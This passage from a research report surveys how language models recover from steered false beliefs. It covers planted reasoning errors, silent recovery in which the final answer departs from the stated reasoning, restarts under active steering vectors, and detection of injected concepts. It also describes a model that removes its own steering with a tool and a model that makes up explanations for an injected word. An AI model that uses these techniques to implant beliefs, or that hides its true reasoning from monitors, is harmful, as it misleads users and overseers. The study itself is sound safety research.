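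| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| R1 671B (reasoning) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

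The two large models without reasoning training recovered on a good share of problems, so reinforcement learning probably strengthens an existing ability. Small models rarely recovered. The instruction-tuned models that Cox and colleagues steered had at most 9 billion parameters, so they may have had little ability to correct themselves even without steering.

QwQ scored 24.0% on GSM8K when the faulty opening came from another model and 66.4% when it had written the opening itself. Silver and colleagues think its tendency to check its reasoning depends on the style of the text it is continuing. A steered model writes in a style close to its own, which should help it recover after the steering stops.

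In one of their examples, the planted text gives a worker called Eliza an overtime rate of 1.5 times her normal rate. Llama 3.3 70B accepts this for a sentence, then notes that the rate in the problem is 1.2 and recalculates. The model could take the correct figure from the prompt. But the Melbourne question doesn't name the capital, so a model could correct "Sydney" only from memory.

### Recovery that never appears in the reasoning

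A model can also reach a wrong conclusion in its reasoning and still give the correct final answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the thinking section. On GSM8K, three R1-Distill models gave the correct final answer after a wrong conclusion in 55 to 78% of cases, and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. In one case, the reasoning concludes that the answer is $20, but the final response correctly gives $18.

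By contrast, Qwen3-4B recovered within its reasoning in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and silently in another 20.1%. On MATH-500, the figures were 81.9% and 10.8%.

The simplest explanation for silent recovery is that the model ignores its reasoning and solves the problem again while writing the response. To test this, Phan and colleagues hid the question in one experiment, leaving the model only the faulty reasoning, and in another made the response begin with "Based on my thinking above". Silent recovery still occurred in both. Silent recovery is the reverse of the lime case, in which a steered model wrote true premises and then gave the false answer. An experimenter who reads only the chain of thought could miss silent recovery and record a steered belief as persistent when the final answer has reverted.

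Models seldom correct their own mistakes this way. Without planted errors, R1-Distill 8B ended its reasoning with a wrong answer on 17.5% of GSM8K questions. It then gave the right answer in about one in nine of those cases, or 1.9% of all questions. Some of the gap in recovery rates between planted errors and the model's own is a selection effect, since models make their own mistakes mostly on questions they find hard. A planted error may also be easier to catch because it conflicts with everything else the model would have written.

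### When is it too late?

Real wrong answers are better than planted errors for studying how a model drifts into a mistake. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used 131 MATH-500 questions that their models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They cut a wrong answer at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, and had the model continue 32 times from each cut. Their base model, R1-Distill with 1.5 billion parameters, was right 50.3% of the time when it started fresh and 38.3% when it continued from the first 30% of a wrong answer. Longer wrong openings lowered accuracy further. Continuing from the first 30% of a correct answer raised accuracy to 70.3%. An opening makes the model more likely to reach the conclusion it was heading toward, but at 30% the effect is still moderate.

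Training changes how much a wrong opening lowers accuracy. When Kim and colleagues trained the model to finish problems from openings of its own wrong answers, starting it with the first 30% of a wrong answer lowered its accuracy by only 6.5 points, or 3.3 in a variant whose training cut every wrong answer at half its length. A model trained instead on ordinary problems of medium difficulty had similar overall accuracy but lost 16.9 points. So two models with similar benchmark scores could differ a lot in how long they hold a steered belief. Training on wrong openings had a mild drawback, as those models also gained less from correct openings.

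These are averages over many questions, and the decline may be less smooth in a single answer. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at the 2026 AIME, a hard American school competition, cut each at ten evenly spaced points, and sampled 16 continuations from every cut. In the attempts they show, the success rate was high from the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. If the drop comes at a different point in each attempt, averaging over many attempts would produce a gradual decline like the one in the MATH-500 experiment.

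That would mean that when steering stops matters more than the total number of steered tokens. The model probably drops the belief if steering stops before the turn, but the text can sustain it if steering stops afterward.

However, part of the drop may come from the token limit. A continuation had to fit into what was left of the original allowance, so a late cut gave the model little room to start over. When Jeon and colleagues doubled the limit in another part of the work, the average accuracy of two methods that promote words of doubt rose from 32.6% to 55.0% and from 35.7% to 57.2%.

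They also tried to redirect the model at the cuts. Inserting "Wait", "Hmm" or an instruction to try another way into the reasoning helped about as little as inserting "turtle". Putting the same words in a new user message raised success substantially, but the new message also ended the model's turn, so the model got a fresh start along with the instruction. Still, the result fits the failures full of "aha moments", in that a model often continues a wrong line of thought after a word of doubt.

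### Do reasoning models recover more often?

Both reasoning models in the table of planted errors did better than models of similar size or smaller. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison, using pairs of "thinking" and instruction-tuned models from the same families, all with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They studied the models' own errors instead of planted ones. GPT-4o marked failures in each answer, such as invalid inferences, factual errors and skipped steps. The recovery rate was the share of answers with at least one failure that still ended correctly.

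| Benchmark | Thinking models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| LogiQA2 (logical reading questions) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

The reversal on LogiQA2 is probably due in part to how recovery is defined. A skipped step counts as a failure, so a shortcut that still reaches the right answer counts as a recovery. The instruction-tuned models took shortcuts in 34.2% of those answers, compared with 20.3% for the thinking models.

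Among answers with a failure, those in which the model corrected itself were right 39 percentage points more often. Self-correction may not have caused this difference, because models may find it easier to correct themselves on easier questions. The correlation was much weaker across all answers, which makes sense if correction helps only when there is an error to correct.

### How much of the checking does any work?

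Reasoning models often check their work, and most of these checks don't change the answer. Across 1,000 attempts by Qwen3-1.7B at competition problems, Vitenko asked the model for its current answer before each paragraph that opened with doubt. The answer was already right before 42.6% of these paragraphs, and the check left it unchanged in 97% of those cases. The 97% covers only answers that were already right, so it doesn't show how often a check corrects a wrong one.

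In 1.8% of doubt episodes, each up to four paragraphs long, the model changed a wrong answer to a right one. A little over half of the episodes began from a wrong answer, so about 3% of those fixed it. These wrong answers include ones that the model had not finished working out. Ten independent episodes with a 3% chance each would fix the answer about 26% of the time, and the model often writes more than ten.

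Vitenko also let the model think until it had given the same interim answer four times in a row. Returning that answer immediately scored 13.7 points lower than letting the model keep thinking. Stopping the thinking there but letting the model write its response scored only 3.9 points lower, so much of the repair could happen in the response itself, as with the silent recoveries from arithmetic slips.

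Even a correct check may have no effect on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step matters by changing the numbers in it slightly and recording how far the probability of the model's final answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

score = ½ × (|shift with earlier steps intact| + |shift with earlier steps altered|)

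Suppose changing a step lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.98 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is then (0.01 + 0.30)/2 = 0.155, and the step matters mainly as a backup. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has almost no effect, which they counted as a score of 0.005 or less. On competition maths, about 35% of the steps were decorative in Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, and nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one, a model that has found an octagon's side to be 4.14 inches writes "Wait", computes it more precisely, and gets 4.14 again.

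Cases where the earlier steps were wrong and the check was right are more informative about steered beliefs. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which a model wrote a correct check but answered from the corrupted steps anyway. They then steered the tokens of the check with a vector built by subtracting decorative steps from influential ones, which led the model to the right answer in at most about 51% of the cases. Because they selected only cases where the model had failed, this figure doesn't measure how often models ignore a correct check. The cases do show that a model can write "parliament sits in Canberra" and still answer as if the capital were Sydney, even when only text pushes it toward that answer.

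### What a planted error leaves intact

A planted error changes only the reasoning text. The model still computes its activations normally and checks steps using the same knowledge as always. A steering vector, however, can interfere with the checking itself. Phan and colleagues made a vector by subtracting the average activation in ordinary responses from the average in responses that had silently recovered. Adding this vector made models better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. Vitenko's vector removed about 89% of doubt paragraphs on MATH-500. It did not reduce accuracy on the easiest problems but reduced it by 8.2 points on the hardest, where checking presumably matters more.

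Both vectors target checking, which a vector for a false fact may not affect. But such a vector could distort what the model recalls when it checks. If it makes "Sydney" more likely whenever the model recalls Australia's capital, a model that writes "Wait, is that right?" will recall Sydney again and continue, more confident than before.

Results from planted errors therefore probably overstate how well a model recovers while steering continues. Qwen3-4B usually corrected planted slips on MATH-500, yet steering changed its tool decisions more often when it reasoned first. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the active steering vector is one plausible reason for the contrast. Planted errors should better predict recovery after steering stops, provided the planted text resembles what a steered model writes. A fluent page of invented support for Sydney is more like the full-length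 wrong thoughts, which models mostly followed, than like a single arithmetic slip.

Most of these experiments also use maths problems, where the question contains nearly everything the model needs to find the error. To contradict a false claim about Australia's capital, the model has to rely on memory, and if any steering is left in the cache, it is most likely to affect what the model recalls about Australia.

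## How do models recover while the steering is still on?

Planted errors can't show whether a model recovers while steering continues, because an active steering vector can interfere with the model's checking. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested for recovery under continued steering in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. The largest of their five models sometimes recovered. It broke off mid-answer, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and went back to the question with the vector still active. The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance.

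This is the most direct evidence that models can recover while the steering is still on, but the vectors pushed them toward an unrelated topic rather than a false belief.

### An answer that starts again

McKenzie and colleagues used 38 everyday requests, such as how to add two fractions, fold a fitted sheet or solve a Rubik's cube. They added a vector for an unrelated concept at every token the model generated. Each vector was one feature from a sparse autoencoder. They excluded features that were already active in the model's normal answer. They also excluded the half of features with the most abstract labels, because concrete intrusions are easier for a model to detect.

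In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B has to explain how to calculate probability while a vector steers it toward human body positions. It tells the reader to stand with feet together and count how often they feel a "zap". A little later it writes "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explains probability properly. The vector still has some effect, because the second attempt also mentions Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

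A second model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts only where the steered model openly started over, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The attempt about body positions scored 0 and the next one scored 75. Four other judge models agreed with one another and with Haiku 90 to 96% of the time on whether an answer contained a restart.

Some concepts derail a model at much lower steering strengths than others, so the researchers set the strength separately for each one, aiming for an average first-attempt score of 30 out of 100.

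### How often it happens

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, or about 360. In about half of these, the last attempt scored higher than the first, which gives

7.4% × 51% ≈ 3.8%

of all answers, or about 185. Any increase in the score counted, so some of these recoveries may have been slight.

The four smaller models (Llama 3.1 8B and the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2) restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 answers, so the normal rate on these requests is very probably below 0.04%. The result doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, since vectors made from random Wikipedia articles led to a restart and an improvement in 3.6% of 278 answers.

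Model size may not fully explain the gap. The researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33 of 80, about 41% of the way through the model, and the other models 48 to 62% of the way through. They chose the earlier layer because it gave clearer results, and they suspect it leaves more layers to correct the disturbance. The models also differ in architecture and training.

Even in the large model, most derailed answers never restarted. Steered first attempts averaged 26 out of 100, but most either stayed on topic or derailed completely. Unsteered answers averaged about 91. If the steered answers that stayed on topic also averaged 91 and the rest scored 0, about 29% would have stayed on topic, and only about a tenth of the derailed answers would have restarted.

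### Why middling strength works best

A restart requires a vector strong enough to put something visibly wrong in the text but weak enough for the model to write a coherent correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weak steering derails 10% of answers and the model restarts in 20% of those, or 2% of all answers. Strong steering might derail every answer but leave the model able to restart in only 1%. Intermediate steering might derail 70% and leave the model able to restart in 10% of those, or 7% of all answers.

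McKenzie and colleagues found such a peak when they tried ten strengths on Llama 3.3 70B. The restart rate was highest, at 2.7%, just below the calibrated strength, and stronger steering reduced the text to repetition. The peak is lower than 7.4% because this test used the same strength for every concept, which was too strong for some and too weak for others. Each strength had only about 226 answers, so the peak is only about six restarts and its exact position is uncertain.

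The same limits should apply to a false belief. A weak vector might never make the model write "Sydney", leaving nothing to correct, and a very strong one might make it keep repeating "Sydney". A low reversion rate at either extreme would be poor evidence of how well the model can correct itself.

### Reading the text is enough to trigger a restart

A model that restarts its answer may be detecting a disturbance in its own activations, or it may just be responding to what it has written. To distinguish between these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues ran a replay test. They prefilled new answers with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic steered answers and let Llama 3.3 70B continue without steering.

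| Set-up | Answers | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, 500 characters prefilled | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,100 characters prefilled | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,500 characters prefilled | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 2,000 characters prefilled | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same requests | not reported | 2–3% | about 50% |

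The unsteered model restarted without any vector to detect, so the text alone can trigger a restart. Steering seems to make it harder both to restart and to improve the answer afterward. Multiplying the rates for these two steps gives the share of answers that restarted and improved, which is about 7 to 13% without steering and 1 to 1.5% with it.

The comparison of restart rates is rough because the test required long stretches of off-topic text, which excluded requests where the steered model had corrected itself early. That is why the steered rate here is 2 to 3% instead of 7.4%. The success rates are more informative because they count only answers in which the model had already restarted. Without the steering vector, nearly every correction worked.

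But the unsteered model explicitly restarted its answer in at most 13.5% of cases, even when the preceding text was unrelated to the question. Some of the other answers may have returned to the topic without an explicit restart, which the judge would not have counted. Others may have stayed on the wrong subject, as the reasoning models did when Yang and colleagues inserted an unrelated line of thought.

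### What keeps the second attempt on topic?

After the restart, the vector still pushes toward body positions, so something must be keeping the answer on probability. One candidate is again the preceding text, since a model that has just written several sentences about probability is likely to write more.

To measure how much this helps, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text in 447 cases where Llama 3.3 70B had recovered. A judge scored each for relevance, on a different scale from the main experiment's. The text that the steered model had actually written after restarting averaged 54.5. When the steered model instead continued from an on-topic opening of the same length, written by the unsteered model, it averaged 30.4. With no on-topic text to start from, it averaged 8.7.

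The on-topic opening raised the score by about 22 points and the real recovery raised it by about 46, so recent on-topic text accounts for a little under half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest several possible sources for the rest. An explicit correction such as "these methods are not real" may guide the model more strongly than a plain on-topic sentence, or restarting may engage other parts of the model. The model might also use the steering vector itself as information about what to suppress.

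Selection may also be a simpler explanation for part of the unexplained half. The researchers chose the 447 runs because the model recovered, which favours runs in which the second attempt happened to go well. The continuations from the on-topic opening were new runs with no such selection. The experiment can't show how much this contributed.

The on-topic opening is the more useful result for steered beliefs, because it shows that on-topic text helps a model resist an active steering vector but doesn't cancel the vector's effect. A model that has written "the capital is Canberra" would have some protection against continued steering toward Sydney, but it could still return to the wrong answer.

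### Raising and lowering the restart rate

McKenzie and colleagues looked for features in Llama 3.3 70B that contribute to restarts. They took its normal answers to the 38 requests, shuffled them so that each answer followed the wrong request, and picked 26 features whose activity differed between matching and mismatched pairs. They then set those features to zero during steering and, as a control, did the same with random features that were about as active. In a separate test, they added a sentence to the request telling the model to stop and "get back on track" if it noticed itself going off-topic.

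| Llama 3.3 70B, steered | Restarted | Restarted and improved | Share of restarts that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| 26 chosen features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| 26 random features set to zero | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |
| Told to watch for going off-topic | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |

Removing the chosen features cut restarts by a quarter, and removing random ones did not. So these features help cause restarts, but three quarters of the restarts still happened without them.

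It is less clear what the features do. If they detected off-topic text, they should all be more active on mismatched answers, but about half were at least as active on matching ones. On 20 new requests, with about 240 answers per condition, removing either group reduced the number of successful restarts from 12 to between 7 and 9. These counts are too small to compare the two groups.

The added sentence had a much larger effect on the restart rate, and the large model responded to it more than the small ones. None of the changes made restarts more successful. In every row, about half of the restarts improved the answer, compared with about 95% once the vector was removed.

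Training a small model to correct itself gave the same result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote examples in which an answer drifts off topic, for instance from adding fractions to Roman aqueducts, followed by an admission of the mistake and a fresh start. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of these and normal answers. In the drifting examples, they trained it only on the correction, so that it wouldn't learn to drift. With more corrections in the mixture, the steered model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that succeeded stayed flat. They trained the model without steering, so it never practiced correcting itself while a steering vector was active.

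Prompts and training can make a model attempt more corrections, but many of those attempts fail while the steering vector is active. If injected false beliefs behave the same way, asking a steered model to double-check its answer might make it express doubt much more often but answer correctly only slightly more often.

### A false belief can be perfectly on topic

If an explanation of probability tells the reader to stand on one spot, the model can detect the error by comparing the answer with the request. But "The capital is Sydney, about 710 km from Melbourne" does answer the question, so the model can detect that error only from memory, which the vector may be distorting. The 26 features came from contrasting relevant and irrelevant answers, so there is no reason to expect them to respond to a relevant falsehood.

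The choice of concepts also made restarts more likely. McKenzie and colleagues filtered out abstract features because models struggle to recognise steering toward them as abnormal, and they did not test steering related to honesty. A false fact about a capital is concrete, but it fits the answer as well as the true one does. I expect it to trigger fewer restarts than body positions did, though no one has run the comparison.

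The experiment may understate how often models recover, for two reasons. Llama 3.3 70B has no reasoning training, and reasoning models interrupt themselves to check their work far more often. The judge also missed silent recoveries, which were common in some of the experiments with planted errors. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual returns to the topic, but it was unreliable. A human reader gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to answers that this judge had scored 8 or more. The 3.8% therefore includes only announced recoveries, and the total could be a good deal higher.

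### Can a model notice the vector itself?

A model might catch a false belief without checking it against any facts if it could tell that something had altered its activations. Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can detect such changes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey injected a vector for a word such as "bread" while the model read the question and answered it.

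At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one. Lindsey counted only cases where the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because a model steered to obsess about something may recognise this after reading a few sentences of its own text. By that standard, a restart triggered by off-topic text isn't introspection. The ability also depended heavily on the prompt. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested in 2 of 50 trials that it had noticed the injection.

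Later experiments found that some models can detect an injected concept but can tell little about it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, the Qwen model reported an injection in 54% of coherent answers, with no false alarms in 30 unsteered trials, but it didn't name the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), two models also reported an injected thought when there was no vector and the prompt only told them they were obsessed with some subject. They still couldn't tell injection from prompting when they were given a separate answer option for prompting. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

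Small models can fail even a yes-or-no question about whether a thought was injected. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* found that steering Llama 3.1 8B made "yes" more likely by the same amount whether the question was about an injected thought or about whether humans can breathe underwater.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the whole effect in that model to a general shift toward saying yes. Asking models where the injection happened is a harder test that avoids this problem. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked words and asked three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to identify the word. The models were right 44 to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. With random vectors of the same length, they did worse than chance. The test used the concepts each model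 had located best in earlier trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for typical concepts.

Zou and colleagues also traced the reports to attention heads. One small group influenced whether the model reported an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. Resetting the first group to its uninjected state mostly stopped the reports, even though the later heads still carried the position. A model can therefore hold information about an injection without reporting it.

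*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that training affects how much a model mentions the steering. Removing the direction that makes Gemma 3 27B refuse requests raised the rate at which it detected steering from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

### Noticing doesn't protect the answer

*Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained seven models to detect when someone was steering them, then tested whether five of them had become harder to steer toward false answers. Before training, the seven models detected at most 8.1% of injected concepts. Afterwards the best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of concepts it hadn't seen in training and gave no false alarms.

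The test on facts used 150 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and paired each right answer with a plausible wrong one. A vector steered the model toward the wrong answer. The table shows how often the model gave that answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

| Model | Gave the steered wrong answer, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
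| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Every model became easier to steer after the training, partly because the untrained models often gave incoherent answers. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, whereas the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also cut Gemma 2 9B's score on the GSM8K maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, and a model that has lost that much ability may also have a weaker grasp of facts. So the experiment doesn't show that awareness makes a model easier to steer, but it gives no sign that awareness helps a model resist.

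This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a steered false belief, but it doesn't test reasoning because the questions call for a short answer. The researchers also didn't ask the models in the same run whether they had noticed the vector. If a model wrote "I detect an injected thought about Sydney" at the start of a chain of thought, it could use that sentence when generating later tokens.

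Some models act against steering when they can. Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that removed the steering. The model called it on about 35% of turns under a strong vector for bad feelings, compared with 4 to 5% under good feelings and about 7% under random directions. It mostly responded to the content of the vector, and a vector for a wrong capital city has no unpleasant content, so this result may not extend to injected beliefs.

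A vector can even remove the mismatch that would lead the model to object. In another experiment, Lindsey prefilled an out-of-place word such as "bread" as the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the reply, the model more often called the word intentional and made up an explanation for it. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect, so the model seems to compare what it wrote with what it had been about to write. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, the text produced by an off-topic vector conflicts with the user's request, which the model can still read in the prompt. With a vector for "Sydney", nothing in the question would conflict with the false sentence, and the model's earlier activations would agree with it.

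## Which steered beliefs are most likely to revert?

A steered model that has to correct "Sydney" from memory should do so more readily if it knows the fact well and writes a lot before answering. The log-odds account of Bigelow and colleagues quantifies both effects.

### The log-odds formula

If a model gives a belief probability p, the log odds of that belief are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are 0 at 50%, 4.6 at 99% and −4.6 at 1%. The full formula is

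log odds = b + aα + γNˢ

Here b is the starting log odds, α is the steering strength, and a is the model's sensitivity to the vector. N is the number of examples in the prompt that support the belief, and γ scales their effect. The exponent s is below 1, so each example adds less than the one before.

The vector adds a fixed amount because Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model represents a belief as a direction in the residual stream. The log odds are then a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream vector h, plus a constant:

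log odds = w · h + c

Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv, which adds α(w · v) to the total. This term doesn't depend on h, so it is the same whatever the model has just read.

When log odds rise steadily with steering strength, probability follows an S-shaped curve, so extra strength has a large effect near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. Llama 3.1 8B followed this curve on personality questions, at strengths from −3 to 3 for three dark traits such as narcissism and from −1.5 to 1.5 for two nihilistic attitudes. At much higher strengths, the probability of the steered answer drifted toward 50%, even after a long prompt full of examples. Guessing also gives 50% on two-choice questions, so a belief that seems half restored under very strong steering may be a sign that the model is guessing.

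Bigelow and colleagues also steered Llama away from a trait while giving it examples of that trait. The steered model needed more examples before it adopted the trait, and the formula predicted the switching point well (a correlation of 0.97). With enough examples, the model gave the trait's answers almost regardless of the steering strength. So text can outweigh a vector that is still active, at least when the experimenters write the text and the model answers in one word. The formula describes averages over many prompts, so it is better suited to predicting flip rates than the course of any one answer.

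*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives a similar S-shaped curve for a simplified language model and compares its predictions with eleven real models. In its analysis, the probability of a whole concept rises steadily with steering strength, but the probability of most single words peaks and then falls, and the peak comes at a different strength in each context. If this also holds for facts, the strength that makes "Sydney" most likely in the first sentence of an answer may not be the best strength for the tenth.

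### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose steering lowers the log odds of the original belief by 6, and the model then writes two reasoning steps that each raise them by 1. The table shows the result for three beliefs that the model holds with different confidence.

| Original belief | Starting log odds | Probability after steering | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
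| 80% | 1.4 | 1% | 7% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 20% | 64% |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 96% | over 99% |

The same steering vector barely changes the firmest belief but nearly erases the weakest. The belief in the middle row flips and then reverts. The 80% belief would need five such steps to get back above 50%.

The formula assumes that evidence accumulates at a declining rate, which makes the two steps less effective. With an exponent of 0.5, they add only as much evidence as 1.4 steps would at a constant rate, so the 99% belief only gets back to 50%. The 80% belief would need 22 steps instead of five.

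The example also assumes that every step supports the truth, but a steered model writes its own steps. Suppose the probability that it writes a step for Canberra equals its current belief in Canberra, and that it otherwise writes a step for Sydney, which subtracts 1. Reasoning then usually strengthens the false belief. Starting from 20%, both steps support Sydney in about 74% of runs, and the belief in Canberra falls to 3%. Both steps support Canberra in only about 8% of runs, and the belief rises to 64%. In the remaining runs, the two steps cancel out.

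Stopping the steering removes the shift of 6 but leaves the text already written. After two steps for Sydney, the log odds of Canberra would be 4.6 − 2 = 2.6, so the model would again give Canberra a probability of 93%. The false belief would need five steps for Sydney to survive without the vector. If the model's true belief had started at 80%, two steps would be enough. So the formula predicts that a belief the model held firmly will return soon after steering stops, while one it held weakly may not return at all.

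No one has tested that prediction on a chain of thought, and there are two reasons to doubt that the formula applies. First, it treats the vector's effect and the weight of the evidence as separate, but a vector for "Sydney" could also change which facts the model recalls or how much weight it gives them. Second, the examples in the prompt gave Llama new information. A model that recalls that parliament sits in Canberra is repeating a fact that already contributed to its 99%, and it isn't clear how much that should add.

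### Steering Gemma 3 toward Sydney

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, describes an experiment much like this report's invented example. Its author, with Claude doing the coding, tried to make Google's Gemma 3 models give wrong answers to factual questions. The first question was what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the model's activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in a sentence about what a caracara is. The author increased the steering strength and measured how many answers contained "owl" at each level. The models also attempted five simple Python problems at each level, to show how much the steering had damaged the models.

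The useful steering strengths are those high enough to produce the wrong answer but not so high that they damage the model too much. This range shrank as the models got larger. The largest models had no useful range because they became incoherent before they called the caracara an owl.

The author then steered the three smaller models on two more questions, using a Canberra-to-Sydney vector for one and a Mercury-to-Venus vector for the other. The range again shrank as model size increased, and the planet question was the easiest to steer. Steering worked less well overall than the author expected.

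These results show whether a false answer appears, but not whether it lasts. An answer that named an owl would have counted as a success even if it included a correction, as would an answer that said a caracara is not an owl. The measure of damage is also coarse, because it uses only five coding problems, each worth 20 points.

Commenters on the post raised other objections. One called the method the simplest version of steering and suggested that larger models may represent concepts in more complicated shapes, so adding a straight vector pushes the activations where they never normally go. Another recommended steering more layers and asking more varied questions. That commenter had tested a different technique, which works through the model's weights, on Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear limit as size increased. A third wondered whether Google's safety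 training had made its open models harder to steer.

The author agreed that better methods should be properly tested and thought that false facts are probably harder to steer than other targets. The author believed that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, so one vector can't easily override them. This would fit the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found when they disabled parts of a model, but the author didn't test this explanation.

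### Do larger models resist steering better?

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found a similar decline with a different target. They steered Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters toward or away from refusing harmful requests. Each question offered two answers, one that refused and one that complied, and the researchers added the vector at every token in one layer at a time. They then took the largest change in the probability of the right answer and fitted a curve to it:

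peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × exp(−0.42 × billions of parameters)

The curve gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest, with nearly all of the decline between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Three constants can fit almost any three falling points, so the formula is a weak basis for predicting what happens at other sizes. Ali and colleagues list scaling up the vector as future work. Larger models might need a stronger vector, but in the Gemma 3 experiment, extra strength broke the larger models first.

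They suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because those models do more computation after it is added. They didn't test that explanation. The model's answer was also a single choice, so there was no long text over which the vector could fade.

Steering can also work better in larger models. Nguyen and Cox (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models questions that contained a cue pointing to an answer, then steered the models to acknowledge the cue in their reasoning. Of the three models tested (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B), steering worked reliably only in the largest. When it worked, it also worked on other kinds of cues and other sets of questions. This shows that size alone doesn't protect a chain of thought from steering, but larger models may still be better at resisting false facts, since admitting to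 a cue doesn't contradict facts the model has learned.

Model size may also matter by changing how much weight a model gives to text. When Bigelow and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, the formula fitted about as well as before, but the model adopted a trait after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. If a large model learns as quickly from its own sentences, a few true sentences about Canberra could outweigh a steering vector whose effect would have lasted longer in a small model, though a few false ones would entrench the steered belief just as fast.

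Llama 3.3 70B restarted off-topic answers more often than smaller models, which fits the idea that large models recover better. GPT-OSS 20B hardly responded to steering, so it doesn't help test that idea.

### Firm facts and facts the model can't check

The worked example predicts that strongly held facts are the hardest to displace. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tested something close to this using training instead of steering. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about a large number of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a marked part of the prompt. The aim was a model that would believe any new fact placed there. The researchers sorted the facts by how strongly the model should disbelieve them:

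- Egregious facts contradict common knowledge, such as the claim that light travels more slowly than sound in air.
- Subtle facts contradict only expert knowledge.
- Altered events change a detail of something that happened before the model's training data ended, such as the measured mass of the Higgs boson.
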